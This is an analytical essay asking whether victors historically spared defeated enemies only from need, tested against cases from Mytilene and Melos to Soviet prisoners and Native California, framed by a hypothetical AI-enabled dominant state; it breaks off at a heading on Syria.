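# Did victors spare defeated enemies only because they had to, and would AI end the need?

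## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

Victorious states and armies have often shown restraint, which here means choosing to do less harm to a defeated enemy than they could. Restraint can be anything from sparing lives to restoring rights. A defeated enemy is a state, army or population that can no longer stop the victor by force. Some victors took tribute and went home. Some disarmed the losing side, punished its leaders and let everyone else go back to work. Many others killed or enslaved whole populations, but restraint was common enough to need explaining.

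One old explanation is that victors spared defeated enemies because harshness would have harmed their own interests. They needed the losers to farm, pay taxes and obey. They also wanted other states to think well of them, and they knew they might lose a later war. Suppose very capable AI made one state or group so strong that no rival or subject population could resist it or retaliate. Many writers call this position a decisive strategic advantage, and it is called AI-enabled dominance here. Such a victor would seem to need nothing from the people it had beaten, and so to have no reason to spare them.

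Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Victors often held back from killing, enslaving or permanently crushing the people they defeated.
2. They held back because they needed the labor and cooperation of the defeated, wanted the approval of outsiders, and feared a reversal, meaning a later change of fortune that would put them at the mercy of those they had beaten, or of their allies.
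3. AI-enabled dominance would remove all of these reasons.
4. Nothing else would hold such a victor back.

So a victor with AI-enabled dominance would not hold back.

The reasons in premise 2 are instrumental motives, which last only while holding back serves the victor's other aims. Each depends on a constraint, a fact about the victor's situation that makes harshness set back those aims. A non-instrumental value, such as the belief that it is wrong to kill prisoners, is a reason to hold back even when harshness would not set back any of the victor's other aims.

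### Why the fourth premise needs its own evidence

Premise 4 resembles premise 2 but makes a separate claim, because premise 2 is about victors who faced constraints and premise 4 is about a victor who faces none. Premise 2 could therefore be true without giving much support to premise 4. Similarly, a driver may well slow down because of a speed camera, but that is weak evidence of how he drives past a school on an empty road without one.

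The trouble is that "they held back because of X" can mean two things. It can mean that the constraint contributed: restraint was more likely, or went further, with the constraint than it would have been without it. Or it can mean that restraint depended on the constraint, so that without it there would have been no restraint at all. In symbols, contribution is

$$P(\text{restraint} \mid \text{constraint}) > P(\text{restraint} \mid \text{no constraint}),$$

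while dependence adds that the right-hand side is close to zero. Imagine a hundred wars, all won by victors who needed something from the losers, in which ninety of the victors showed mercy. Perhaps the need raised the chance of mercy from 60% to 90%. Perhaps it raised it from nothing to 90%. A historian who has only those hundred wars to look at will count the same ninety cases either way, and yet the two possibilities give opposite answers about a victor with no needs.

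Premise 2 is easy to defend in its weak form, but that form does not establish premise 4. The strong form comes much closer, but defending it requires evidence that cases of constrained victors cannot provide.

A victor may have had merciful values that were real but too weak to prevail on their own, so that restraint required both the values and the constraint. Removing the constraint would then end the mercy, even if the victor's pity were proven beyond doubt. Some non-instrumental values also favor harshness. One is retribution, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not their suffering does any good, which is as independent of the victor's interests as pity is.

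Restraint also comes in degrees, running roughly from sparing the enemy's lives to sparing their liberty, property and political rights. A victor who needs labor has a reason to keep people alive, but they can work as slaves or tenants, so the same need may leave their liberty and property unprotected. A victor who wants outside approval has a reason to spare whatever outsiders can see and care about. A victor who fears a reversal of power could offer generous terms at every level, or could kill everybody who might one day come back for revenge. A motive that explains why a population survived may not explain why it got its courts and elections back.

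### Mytilene, 427 BC

Athens debated most of this in public in 427 BC. Mytilene, the chief city of the island of Lesbos, was an Athenian ally with its own fleet, and it revolted in 428 during the war between Athens and Sparta. *How to Address the Athenian Assembly* (Harris, 2013) attributes the revolt to the city's wealthier citizens. Their leader gave heavy armor to the common people only when Spartan help was clearly going to come too late. The people then stopped taking orders, demanded grain and threatened to make their own peace. The government surrendered on terms that let Athens do as it wished, although Mytilene could send envoys to plead its case.

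In *The Mitylenian Debate*, Thucydides reports that the Athenian assembly voted in a fury to kill every adult man in Mitylene and enslave the women and children, and sent a galley with the order. By the next day, many citizens had begun to think it cruel to condemn a whole city for the acts of the guilty. The authorities saw that most people wanted to reconsider, so they called a new debate.

Cleon, the politician who had carried the first motion, defended it on two grounds. He said the Mytileneans deserved to die because Athens had left them independent and honored and they had attacked it deliberately, and mercy was for people who do wrong against their will. Killing them would also serve Athens's interests. If a city suffered nothing very terrible for a failed revolt, other allies would revolt on the slightest pretext, and Athens would spend money and lose lives winning back ruined towns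 that no longer yielded revenue. Cleon listed pity among the failings most fatal to an empire, and he asked the assembly to consider what the Mytileneans would have done had they won.

Diodotus, who spoke against him, told the assembly that the question was how to make the Mytileneans useful to Athens, not whether they were guilty. He would recommend neither death for the guilty nor indulgence for people with a claim to it unless it was good for the city. He argued that the threat of death does not deter cities from revolting, because no city revolts without believing that it will win. But the threat does change how a rebel city behaves once it sees that it is losing. If it can still get terms, it will surrender while it has money to refund the cost of the war and pay tribute afterwards, but if it faces massacre whether it surrenders early or late, it will hold out to the end, and Athens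 will pay for a long siege and take possession of a ruin. Diodotus added that the common people in the subject cities were mostly friendly to Athens. The commons of Mytilene had handed over the town as soon as they had weapons, and if Athens killed them anyway, the next oligarchs to plan a revolt would have the whole population behind them.

Both men were intelligent, and both appealed to revenue and the security of Athens's empire, but they reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about how other people would react. An instrumental motive can therefore lead a victor to spare defeated enemies or to refuse, depending on the reaction he expects.

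Diodotus's motion narrowly carried on a show of hands. A second galley set out about a day and a night after the first. Mytilene's envoys gave its crew wine and barley-cakes and promised them a great deal if they arrived in time. The first crew had made no haste on what Thucydides calls "so horrid an errand". The second ship arrived just after Paches, the Athenian commander, had read the decree.

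Athens still killed the men whom Paches had sent over as ringleaders, on another motion of Cleon's. Thucydides puts them at rather more than a thousand, but that number may be corrupt. A footnote in the Loeb translation of his *History of the Peloponnesian War* records a conjecture by the scholar Steup that the text should read thirty, because a thousand fits badly with earlier passages. Harris sees no such difficulty and takes the thousand to be roughly the upper-class group that began the revolt. Diodotus had urged the assembly to try these prisoners calmly, or at its leisure. *The dikê of Diodotus*, a conference abstract, interprets this as offering angry voters a smaller group to take revenge on.

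The rest of the population was neither killed nor enslaved, but Athens pulled down the walls, took the fleet and annexed Mytilene's towns on the mainland. It divided the land of Lesbos, except for Methymna's, into 3,000 allotments, reserved 300 for the gods and gave the others to Athenian shareholders. The Lesbians went on farming the same fields and paid two minae a year for each allotment, which the Loeb editor calculates as 90 talents in all. Sparing the farmers but taking their land is about what one would expect from a victor that valued the losers as a source of income.

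The episode gives some support to each side of the argument. Diodotus explicitly disclaimed pity in the speech that saved Mytilene, and he won by a handful of votes, as premise 2 would lead us to expect. But the Athenians had already repented of the decree before he spoke about revenue, and without that change of mood there would have been no second vote.

Diodotus's choice of arguments is also weaker evidence about the voters than it looks. Greek speakers conventionally argued about advantage in an assembly and about justice in a court, and in Harris's reading Diodotus followed this convention while Cleon broke it. Diodotus still included one argument from justice, that killing the commons would wrong Athens' benefactors, and Harris points out that several scholars have missed it. Orwin (1984), in *The Just and the Advantageous in Thucydides*, finds it misleading to say that Diodotus argues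 merely from interest, but also misleading, on a deeper level, to say that he argues from justice.

Most likely, some people voted for the motion out of pity and others for the sake of the tribute. If so, the margin was thin enough that losing either group would have meant a massacre. The restraint would then have depended on both pity and interest, and people who cite the debate as evidence for only one are leaving out the other.

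Suppose Athens had needed no tribute and had no other allies who might revolt. Diodotus would have had almost no argument left for sparing Mytilene. Cleon would have lost his second argument, since there would have been no one to deter. The assembly would have had to choose between its pity and its wish to punish, with no calculation of Athens's interests to support either. On that choice, it had voted to punish on the first day and regretted it on the next.

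### Melos, 416 BC

Eleven years later Athens sent an expedition against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, puts the island's population at perhaps 3,000 and the expedition at 38 warships and about 3,000 fighting men. Before attacking, the Athenians sent envoys to talk to the island's leaders. Thucydides gives the exchange at length in book 5 of his history, which Fordham University reproduces.

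The envoys began by ruling out any talk of justice. They said that justice applies only when the two sides are equally strong, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Bosworth thinks the principle is subtler than the usual reading. On his account, states settle a dispute by justice when necessity constrains them both, so even two very unequal powers can strike a fair bargain if each needs it. When necessity constrains only one side, fairness no longer matters. Read this way, the envoys stated something very close to premise 2 some twenty-four centuries before anyone applied it to AI.

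The Athenians had barred the Melians from talking about right, so the Melians argued that restraint was in Athens's interest. They first said that Athens should preserve the custom of letting people in danger appeal to fairness, because if Athens itself fell, it would face the heaviest vengeance. The envoys replied that they were content to take this risk, and that a rival empire such as Sparta was less terrible to the beaten than rebellious subjects would be. The Melians then argued that an attack on one neutral would make enemies of all the others. The envoys answered that the mainland states gave them little alarm, but that they did worry about their own subjects, who would take a free Melos as proof that Athens was weak. The Athenians' concern about how others saw them was therefore a reason to be harsh.

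The Athenians' offer was fairly moderate by the standards of the time. Melos would pay tribute and keep its land, and the envoys said openly that Athens would gain by not destroying it. The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and in Sparta. After a siege and some treachery inside the town, they surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 colonists to settle there.

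| | Life | Liberty | Property | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mytilene, first decree | death for all adult men | slavery for women and children | no free owners left | none |
| Mytilene, outcome | ringleaders killed, the rest spared | kept | land lost, then farmed for rent | walls, fleet and mainland towns lost |
| Melos, Athenian offer | safe | safe | land kept, tribute due | independence lost, institutions kept |
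| Melos, outcome | all captured men killed | women and children sold | land to 500 colonists | none |

Melos seems to test the argument in a way that Mytilene did not, because Athens considered the constraints, declared that they did not bind it, and then destroyed the city. But the evidence for the massacre is much stronger than the evidence for what the Athenian envoys felt about the risk of reversal. Thucydides, as Bosworth observes, gives no motive for the killings and does not record the decree that authorized them. The dialogue is also a reconstruction. Bosworth believes it is a more polished version of a real exchange, whereas the nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought it was invented.

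Mytilene and Melos also differed in more than the constraints on Athens. *Athens and Melos*, an encyclopedia article, stresses that Mytilene had rebelled, while Athens attacked Melos in peacetime and punished it simply for resisting. The Melians had also held out through a siege, whereas the commons of Mytilene had forced an early surrender. Diodotus's argument for rewarding cities that surrender early gives no reason to spare one that holds out.

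Two other towns suggest that the timing of surrender mattered a good deal. Scione and neighboring Mende both revolted from Athens in 423 BC. Scione held out under blockade until after the peace of 421, and the Athenians then killed the men and enslaved everyone else, as a decree of Cleon's had required. Bosworth notes that Mende, which rebelled later, should have incurred the same punishment. Mende fell at once because its people were divided, and the Athenian generals prevented a general massacre and let the citizens keep their property and constitution.

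The Melians turned out to be right about the risk. Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC, and the historian Xenophon, in a passage hosted by Perseids, writes that nobody in the city slept the night the news came, because they expected to suffer what they had done to Melos. But the Athenian envoys had been right about Sparta. *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, hosted by Livius, describes what happened when Athens sued for peace. Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed, but the Spartans said they would not enslave a Greek city that had done such service to Greece. That reason is non-instrumental on its face. However, Sparta also had no obvious interest in helping Thebes expand by removing Athens, so this case doesn't isolate Sparta's motive any better than the other cases isolate theirs.

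### Germany and Japan after 1945

Occupied Germany and Japan are the most obvious modern examples. By late summer 1945, neither country could have stopped the Allies from doing almost anything to it. The Allies executed some of the leaders and took territory, and the Soviet Union held large numbers of prisoners for years as laborers. In Japan and the western zones of Germany, however, the occupiers showed restraint at every level. They shipped in food and helped restart the economy, and within ten years Japan and West Germany were governing themselves again.

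The American occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 are close to useless as a test, because every motive for leniency was present at once. The Americans relied on Japan's existing ministries to run the country, and they wanted German industry for the recovery of Western Europe. They were competing with the Soviet Union for the loyalty of onlookers everywhere. They remembered that Germany had rearmed within twenty years of the settlement of 1919. And many of the officials and voters involved presumably thought that starving a beaten population was wrong. We can't tell whether the occupations would have gone differently if any one of these motives had been missing.

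Scholars who disagree about the period face the same difficulty. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory*, studies the settlements that followed the great modern wars, including 1945, and argues that powerful states try to build stable and cooperative relations. The kind of order that results, he says, depends on their ability to make commitments and restrain their own power. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book but doubts that institutions such as NATO effectively limit a dominant state. If Schweller is right, something other than the institutions restrained the United States, and we cannot tell from the record of 1945 whether it was the Soviet army, the price of coal or conscience.

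### What a better case would look like

A case can separate the motives when one constraint changed or was missing while the others stayed roughly the same. For example, a victor might need the labor of the defeated in one decade but not in the next, or it might rule two conquered groups while outsiders watch how it treats only one of them. If restraint disappears along with the constraint, that is evidence that it depended on the constraint. If restraint only weakens, the constraint contributed to it, but so did other things. If restraint doesn't change, the constraint probably had no effect, however often people at the time mentioned it. It helps to look at each grade of restraint separately, since a victor may go on sparing lives after it has stopped respecting property.

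Bosworth's account of Athens and Sparta contains a small comparison of this kind. In 425 BC Sparta badly needed peace because Athens had trapped some of its soldiers on the island of Sphacteria. Athens was under no such pressure, and it demanded the return of territory it had given up twenty-one years earlier. Athens demanded less once it also needed peace, and in 421 the two cities worked out terms that both accepted as fair. Sparta could still fight in both years, so this is evidence about bargaining between enemies, not about mercy to people who have lost the power to resist. For those people, the nearest equivalent to Sparta's bargaining power was often the work they could do.

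## The need for the labor and cooperation of the defeated

Diodotus warned the Athenians that a ruined city would pay them no tribute. A massacre also deprives the victor of farmers, miners and local officials it could have used. But living subjects eat, need guarding, and take up land the victor may want for something else. Their labor protects them only if it is worth more to the victor than their food and land, and only if the victor can't easily get the same work from others.

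Roman lawyers thought that their word for a slave came from this bargain. *The Institutes*, Justinian's sixth-century textbook of Roman law, derives *servi* (slaves) from *servare* (to preserve), because generals order their captives to be sold and so preserve them instead of killing them. The derivation is probably false. Lewis and Short, in their Latin dictionary, prefer a root connected with weight, and Parvulescu (2010), in *Lat. servus*, endorses the linguist Émile Benveniste's view that *servus* cannot come from *servare*.

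The passage is still good evidence of what the lawyers believed about captives. They thought death was the usual alternative to slavery, but they didn't consider slavery a kindness, since they called it contrary to natural right. In their account, generals spare captives in order to sell them.

### Taxing north China instead of clearing it

The Mongols began their campaigns against north China in 1211 and held much of it by 1229, when Ögedei succeeded his father, Genghis Khan. *Yelü Chucai’s Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (Sletneva, 2022) describes how commanders ran the districts they had captured and kept what they took, so the generals grew rich while the court's treasury stayed empty. One faction at court concluded that the Chinese were useless and proposed to wipe them out and turn their fields into pasture.

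Yelü Chucai (1189–1243) argued against this. He was a Khitan, whose people had once ruled the region, and he had served the Jin dynasty before he joined the Mongols as an astrologer and secretary. The main source for the episode is a funerary inscription of 1267, which de Rachewiltz translates in *Sino-Mongol culture contacts in the XIII century* (1960). In the inscription, Yelü asks how anyone can call such people useless when nobody has tried to get anything from them. He promises that taxes on land, trade, liquor, salt and iron will yield 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and 400,000 bushels of grain a year. Ögedei replies that this would be more than the state needs, and tells him to try.

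Yelü set up tax offices in ten districts and staffed them with scholars and former Jin officials. In September 1231 the collectors brought Ögedei the revenue Yelü had promised, and Ögedei immediately promoted him. A census in the 1230s counted 1.73 million households, or about eight and a half million people.

Historians have good reason to be careful with this story, because Yelü's achievements are known only from Chinese sources. De Rachewiltz points out that neither the Persian historians nor the *Secret History of the Mongols* mentions him, and the orientalist W. Barthold suspected that Chinese writers had inflated his role. The later biographies all depend on the 1267 inscription, whose author knew Yelü personally. One of them appears in the dynasty's official history, and Humble (2018), in *Biographical rhetorics*, finds that the history's compilers shaped some of their biographies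 considerably for effect.

The inscription also includes a talking one-horned animal that tells Genghis Khan to go home. Yelü explains that heaven has sent it as a warning against bloodshed, and Genghis withdraws his army the same day. Humble, in *Chinggis Khan versus the Unicorn*, reads this as a tale that makes Yelü more than the equal of his warlike rulers. The pasture debate also presents Yelü this way, so it may have been partly shaped by the same wish to elevate him.

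The Mongols did spare the population and tax it, whoever persuaded them. De Rachewiltz concludes that they adopted Chinese methods of government only to exploit the country more efficiently. If he is right, the man who made the decision spared people because they were useful. Yelü himself may have wanted to save them and, like Diodotus at Athens, chosen the argument his audience would accept. He reportedly asked the Mongols for mercy on several other occasions.

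A population's labor gives a victor a reason for restraint only once the victor can see how to collect the proceeds. In this story, the Chinese could have paid taxes all along, but the court gained nothing from them until someone set up offices to collect the taxes.

### Soviet prisoners in German hands

German treatment of Soviet prisoners of war is a better test, because Germany's need for their labor changed within a few months while its ideology did not.

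Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and captured 3.35 million soldiers within half a year, according to NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *Soviet prisoners of war*. By February 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners had died, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*. The museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* puts the totals for the whole war at 5.7 million captured and 3.3 million dead, a death rate of about 57%. The Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* puts the death rate at about two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with those totals.

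Hitler and his generals expected to win quickly and had no plans to bring Soviet prisoners to Germany as workers. They saw the prisoners as Slavs and communists, and therefore as a danger on German soil. Industrialists and parts of the army wanted the prisoners' labor from the start, but Hitler overruled them. When the advance stalled, German soldiers could not go home to their jobs, and by October the labor shortage threatened the war effort. *Soviet POWs in Wehrmacht Camps* (Kobylarz-Buła, 2023) and the museum's accounts together give the following sequence.

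| | What German authorities decided | What happened to the prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 1941 | Hitler limits Soviet labor in Germany to 120,000 men, for the army's use only | Hunger and disease spread through open-air camps |
| October 1941 | The army cuts rations in the east; at the end of the month the leadership allows mass labor | Camps start sorting the fit from the unfit |
| November–December 1941 | The army high command explains how to restore prisoners' ability to work | About 400,000 die in two months |
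| January–March 1942 | Hitler authorizes better treatment; the high command issues new rules on food and housing | Deaths reach about two million; only 187,000 prisoners are working by March |
| Spring 1942 | The army rescinds its order to shoot captured political officers | The death rate begins to fall |
| 1943–1944 | A significant increase in rations comes only in spring 1944 | Death rates rise again |

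At its worst in 1941, the prisoners' death rate was up to 2% a day, especially in the occupied Soviet and Polish territories, according to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military-history site. At that rate, half the prisoners in a camp would die in about five weeks. The officials who cut the rations in October knew this would kill many of the prisoners.

The army high command was unusually frank about its motive in the leaflet it issued in December for camp commanders and the businesses that used the prisoners. It called for better care because weak men held up production. The leaflet didn't raise the ration. It recommended serving the hot meal in two halves, spreading the bread over the day and heating the barracks, so that prisoners would not burn off their food keeping warm. Employers were to start prisoners on light work and increase the load as they recovered. The high command expected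 businessmen to do this because they would profit from the extra output. Three months earlier, a circular to camp guards had ruled out leniency even for prisoners who worked hard and obeyed, according to the Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten.

The German authorities had found a use for the prisoners, but nobody in these documents seems to have changed his mind about what they deserved. The sorting that began in October followed the same reasoning. According to Weapons and Warfare, the authorities separated prisoners they judged "fit for labor" from others, whom they left to die. A need for labor doesn't protect people who are too sick to work, and in this case the captors had made most of the sick prisoners sick themselves.

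The fall in deaths is harder to interpret than the change in policy, because some of it would have happened anyway. So many prisoners had died by spring 1942 that, in many camps, the existing food was enough for the survivors, according to Weapons and Warfare. The winter had also ended, as had the typhus epidemic in most camps, and the weakest men were already dead. The labor program probably saved some lives, but nobody can say how many.

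It did not help very much, either. Subtracting the two million early deaths from the total leaves about 1.3 million prisoners who died after February 1942, when Germany was supposed to be preserving its workforce. Kobylarz-Buła describes working days of more than twelve hours and food that depended on each man's output. Some businesses and camp commanders refused to look after people whom years of propaganda had taught them to despise, and the security services kept opposing the use of Soviet prisoners in Germany. In Kobylarz-Buła's account, the German state never decided whether to employ these men or exterminate them. Death rates rose again in 1943 and 1944, when Germany needed workers more than ever.

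Prisoners who could fight or do police work gained more than prisoners who could dig. The German authorities at first refused to recruit them in large numbers, but changed this policy from late 1941, and by May 1944 had released more than 800,000 prisoners from the camps. The number who joined military or police units, rather than taking civilian jobs, is unknown, and the authorities also selected men for release by nationality. Still, the difference makes sense, because a guard can force a starving man to shovel, but a captor who hands a man a rifle needs some willingness from him and has to offer something in return. The Mongols' Chinese tax officials were in a similar position to the armed prisoners. So a need for labor may protect only the lives of the defeated, while a need for cooperation can protect their liberty too.

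Autumn 1941 comes closer than any other case so far to supporting the strong form of premise 2. German leaders saw little use for most of their prisoners and let hundreds of thousands of them die. But they also had reasons to want these deaths. They wanted Soviet food for Germany, so each death left them more of it, which would not matter to a victor with plenty to eat. Their ideology also favored these men's deaths, and the same army kept more than 96% of its British and American prisoners alive. The case shows how a victor behaved when it had no need for the defeated and also believed they ought to disappear. A victor with no need and milder beliefs might behave differently.

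### German prisoners in Soviet hands

The Soviet Union held about three million German prisoners in 1945. It had every reason to hate them, but it badly needed workers to rebuild. Tufts University's *Soviet Union*, a case study of these prisoners, reports that their mortality fell from 14.5% in 1945 to 1.7% in 1947. The need for labor can help to explain why the Soviets kept prisoners at all, but it can't easily explain the fall in mortality, because they needed labor in 1945 as well.

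Other causes fit the timing better. Many Germans were already in poor health when the Soviets captured them, after weeks or months of fighting, and those men would have died early in captivity. The camps also sent home prisoners who had become too sick or weak to work, so the people most likely to die were no longer counted. More food may have helped, although postwar harvests were poor and undernourishment remained the leading cause of death until 1947. Soviet records are also incomplete. Most scholars put total German deaths in Soviet captivity, including the war years, at about 1.1 million, around three times the official count.

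The pattern of releases is better evidence about the labor motive. According to the historian Andreas Hilger, the Soviets often kept prisoners working while they were fit and sent them home when they weren't, though not consistently. Being fit for work had improved a prisoner's chance of surviving in German camps, but in Soviet camps it also lengthened his captivity.

France also used German prisoners for rebuilding, and about 20,000 of them died there, many while doing dangerous work such as clearing minefields. A captor who uses prisoners to clear mines has little reason to protect any one of them as long as others can replace him.

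### Victors who wanted the land

Prisoners of war have little that their captors want except their labor. Most defeated peoples also have land, and a victor who wants to live on it has a reason to get rid of them. The historian Patrick Wolfe built a theory on this difference between wanting labor and wanting land in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Colonizers who lived off native labor, as the British mostly did in India, needed the natives alive and working, but settlers who came to farm for themselves saw the natives as an obstacle.

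Wolfe thought that the difference explained why American racial rules treated black and Native ancestry differently. Slaveholders gained from every additional slave, so a single black ancestor was enough to make a person black. Settlers gained when fewer people had a claim to the land, so Native Americans with white ancestors counted as less Native. He thought that settlers could eliminate Native people by killing them, but also by driving them out, taking away their children or absorbing them into settler society.

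Ögedei's court had faced a similar choice, between pasture and taxes. The newcomers to California wanted both the land and the labor, so California is a hard test of Wolfe's distinction.

When American forces seized California from Mexico in 1846, ranchers there already depended on Native workers. In 1848 the military governor, Richard Mason, reported that more than half of the roughly 4,000 people digging for gold were Native. An 1850 state law let settlers take custody of Native children and let courts hire out Native adults judged to be vagrants. Most of the Native population still did not survive, which suggests that a use for people's labor was not enough to protect them.

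Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), estimates that California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but by his count newcomers also killed at least 9,500 Native people, and perhaps 16,000 or more, between 1846 and 1873. The state government paid for militia expeditions against them.

Native Californians' labor did not save them, likely in part because newcomers could soon replace them. California had perhaps 15,000 non-Native inhabitants in early 1848, and the 1860 census counted about 380,000 people. Economists have found that mass killing is less common where labor is more productive, but even productive workers are dispensable if others can do the same work.

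Native labor also benefited only a few people, mostly ranchers, while many miners and small farmers got nothing from it. Some miners attacked the ranchers' Native crews because they resented competing with them. Some ranchers protected their workers. John Bidwell, for instance, kept the Mechoopda people on his land at Chico when neighbors wanted them gone. Because the people doing the killing were often not the ones who lost workers by it, it would be misleading to treat "the victor" in California as a single person weighing labor against land.

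The demand for labor also caused some of the killing. Native children were sold as servants, and kidnappers murdered parents to take them. Wolfe's distinction helps explain why killing and expulsion went so far in California, but it doesn't divide conquerors neatly into two kinds, because the same settlers could want a people's land and also sell their children.

### When the need was real and made no difference

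Germany's labor shortage did not stop the murder of Europe's Jews. During 1942, while the army was trying to keep Soviet prisoners alive for work, the SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor* treats this contrast as a sign of how committed the regime was to the killing.

In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who ran the German civil administration in the Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry answered in December that economic considerations should in principle play no part. The same month, the army high command issued its leaflet on restoring Soviet prisoners to working strength. Germany was thus applying opposite rules to two groups in its power at the same time, while facing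 the same shortage of workers. Police squads also searched the prisoner-of-war camps for Jewish soldiers and took them away to be shot.

The SS exploited Jewish labor, and being fit for work postponed some people's deaths, occasionally long enough for them to survive the war. But for the regime as a whole, the wish to kill Jews outweighed the need for workers. Nazi leaders also imagined the Jews as a mortal enemy, so some would have described the murders as a matter of security. That belief came from their ideology, and calculating the value of Jewish labor would not have corrected it.

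This counts against a simple reading of premise 2, on which a victor's interests alone determine how it treats the defeated. Here the regime's values overrode a pressing material interest and led it to murder. A victor's beliefs can therefore decide the outcome even when acting on them badly harms its interests, and they presumably matter more when acting on them does no such harm.

### The same need is a reason to enslave

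It is strange to regret losing the need for labor, because that need has also been one of the main reasons for conquering people. The general in Justinian's account sells his captives instead of killing them. Where buyers pay well, some commanders will go to war to take captives, and people who would otherwise have lived in peace will be enslaved. Counting only the prisoners whom slavery saved from death leaves out everyone it put in danger.

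Removing the need for labor would therefore put the lives of the defeated at greater risk but make their enslavement less likely. A victor whose machines can do all its work has one less reason to feed a defeated population, and the Soviet prisoners of 1941 show how deadly that can be. But such a victor would also have no economic reason to keep fit men in a mine for years after a war, or to pay kidnappers for children. Some people might still want slaves for status or out of cruelty, but they would no longer have an industry to defend.

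The argument that victors would kill or enslave the defeated once AI ended the need for them is too broad. A victor that didn't need their labor would lose less by killing or neglecting them, but it would also have no reason to force them to work. It could leave them alone, starve them or drive them off their land. Its choice would depend partly on how much it wanted the land and partly on what other people, including its own soldiers, would tolerate.

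## The approval of outsiders and the obedience of the victor's own side

A victor that doesn't need the labor of the people it has defeated may still need the cooperation of others. Foreign governments can refuse to recognize it, trade with it, lend it money or fight beside it. These governments, and the publics and institutions that influence them, are the victor's outside audience. The victor also depends on its own agents, the soldiers, officials and workers who carry out its orders. If they refuse, it can't kill or expel a population.

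Own agents are a fourth constraint, and premise 2, which lists only the usual three, is incomplete without them.

### What outsiders need before they can protect anyone

Outsiders can make harshness expensive only if they find out about it, care enough to act, and control something the victor wants. As a rough model, the expected cost to the victor is

$$C = s \times a \times L,$$

where $s$ is the chance that outsiders learn of the harm, $a$ is the chance that they act once they know, and $L$ is the value to the victor of what they would then withhold. Suppose a government stands to lose $10 billion in aid, with an 80% chance of discovery and a 25% chance that donors would act. Its expected cost is $2 billion. If it expels foreign observers and cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the cost drops to $250 million, and it has not had to spare anybody.

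Only benefits that depend on how the victor behaves belong in $L$. Aid that will arrive either way gives no reason for restraint, even if the victor badly needs it.

A victor that wants approval has a reason to be merciful only if the people it wants to please favor mercy. Outsiders may oppose it, as Corinth and Thebes did when they urged Sparta to destroy Athens.

### Measuring the effect of publicity

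Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse!*, tested whether public condemnation reduces mass killing already under way. He studied genocides and politicides in progress between 1976 and 2008. A politicide is the mass killing of people for their political opposition, not their ethnicity or religion. Using ordered logit, a kind of regression for ranked outcomes such as levels of severity, he found that condemnation by each of Amnesty International, the media of rich countries and the UN Commission on Human Rights made the killing less severe.

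This is a hard test, because these governments had already decided to kill on a large scale. But the effect of a single report may be small. Peace Science Digest summarizes another study, in which one Amnesty report raised from 63% to 66.5% the chance that a hypothetical politicide would become less severe. In that study, shaming helped only in politicides. Perhaps a regime that kills opponents to stay in power will stop when killing threatens its power, while a regime that wants an ethnic group gone will accept greater losses to achieve that, as Germany did when it murdered Jewish workers it needed. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers could not test their own either.

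Hendrix and Wong (2012) found that shaming was associated with better human rights in autocracies, but with no change or a decline in democracies and mixed regimes. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviewed the evidence and also found mixed results, with little evidence about what makes the tactic work.

The effect of condemnation is hard to measure partly because of its timing. Researchers quoted in USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *name and shame campaign* (2015) found that the Red Cross voiced concern thirteen times during the Bosnian war, eleven of them mildly. It tended to speak only after a massacre, and the killing did not decline in the following weeks. When condemnation follows atrocities, a simple comparison can make it look useless or even harmful. Yearly data can hide the order of events, since a massacre in March, a report in June and a lull in November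 all go into the same row. *Human rights "naming & shaming" and civil war violence* (2012) concludes that such data cannot separate the possible mechanisms.

### Measuring the effect of a court

The International Criminal Court can try people for genocide and war crimes, but it has no police and relies on states to make arrests. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, argued that it can still deter killing because leaders may fear a trial, or what donors, voters and allies will do to an accused war criminal.

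Jo and Simmons studied 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had fought a civil war since 1945, using data from 1989 to 2011. They measured how many civilians each side deliberately killed, according to media reports. In 2017 they corrected an error in the rebel data, which did not change the results for governments. The table converts their estimates into deaths for a case in which 100 civilians would otherwise have died. The corrected rebel figures are calculated from their published coefficients.

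| | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Government killing, if the state has ratified the court's treaty | 53 |
| Government killing, with one more investigation a year for three years | 57 |
| Government killing, if the state strengthens its own law on these crimes by one step | 61 |
| Rebel killing, with more action by the prosecutor | 83 at first, about 89 after the correction |
| Rebel killing, if the state has ratified | no clear change at first, about 171 after the correction |

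Foreign aid seems to matter too. Governments that had ratified killed fewer civilians the more aid they received, while aid made little difference among those that had not. Ratification also reduced killings much less among governments that got no aid. Both findings fit the idea that outsiders need leverage.

But states choose whether to join the court, and those that join may differ from the rest. The most serious possibility, according to Jo and Simmons, is that a liberalizing government both ratifies the treaty and stops killing civilians, without either causing the other. They controlled for regime type and for each state's record of trials and amnesties, and they compared ratifying states with similar states that had not ratified. The effect remained, but they concede that matching can't remove differences that nobody measured.

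Earlier studies found that economically dependent states were more likely to join the court, so the estimate comes largely from governments with a reason to please donors. This is a bigger problem for applying it to victors, since it may be accurate for those governments but very weak evidence about a victor that needs no one's money. Even at face value, the estimate shows only that outside pressure contributes to restraint, not that it is necessary. The court also had little effect in Sudan or Libya, even though it issued indictments there. According to Dancy (2024), experts still disagree about whether international courts prevent atrocities at all, and some think they increase violence.

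### Syria after Assad

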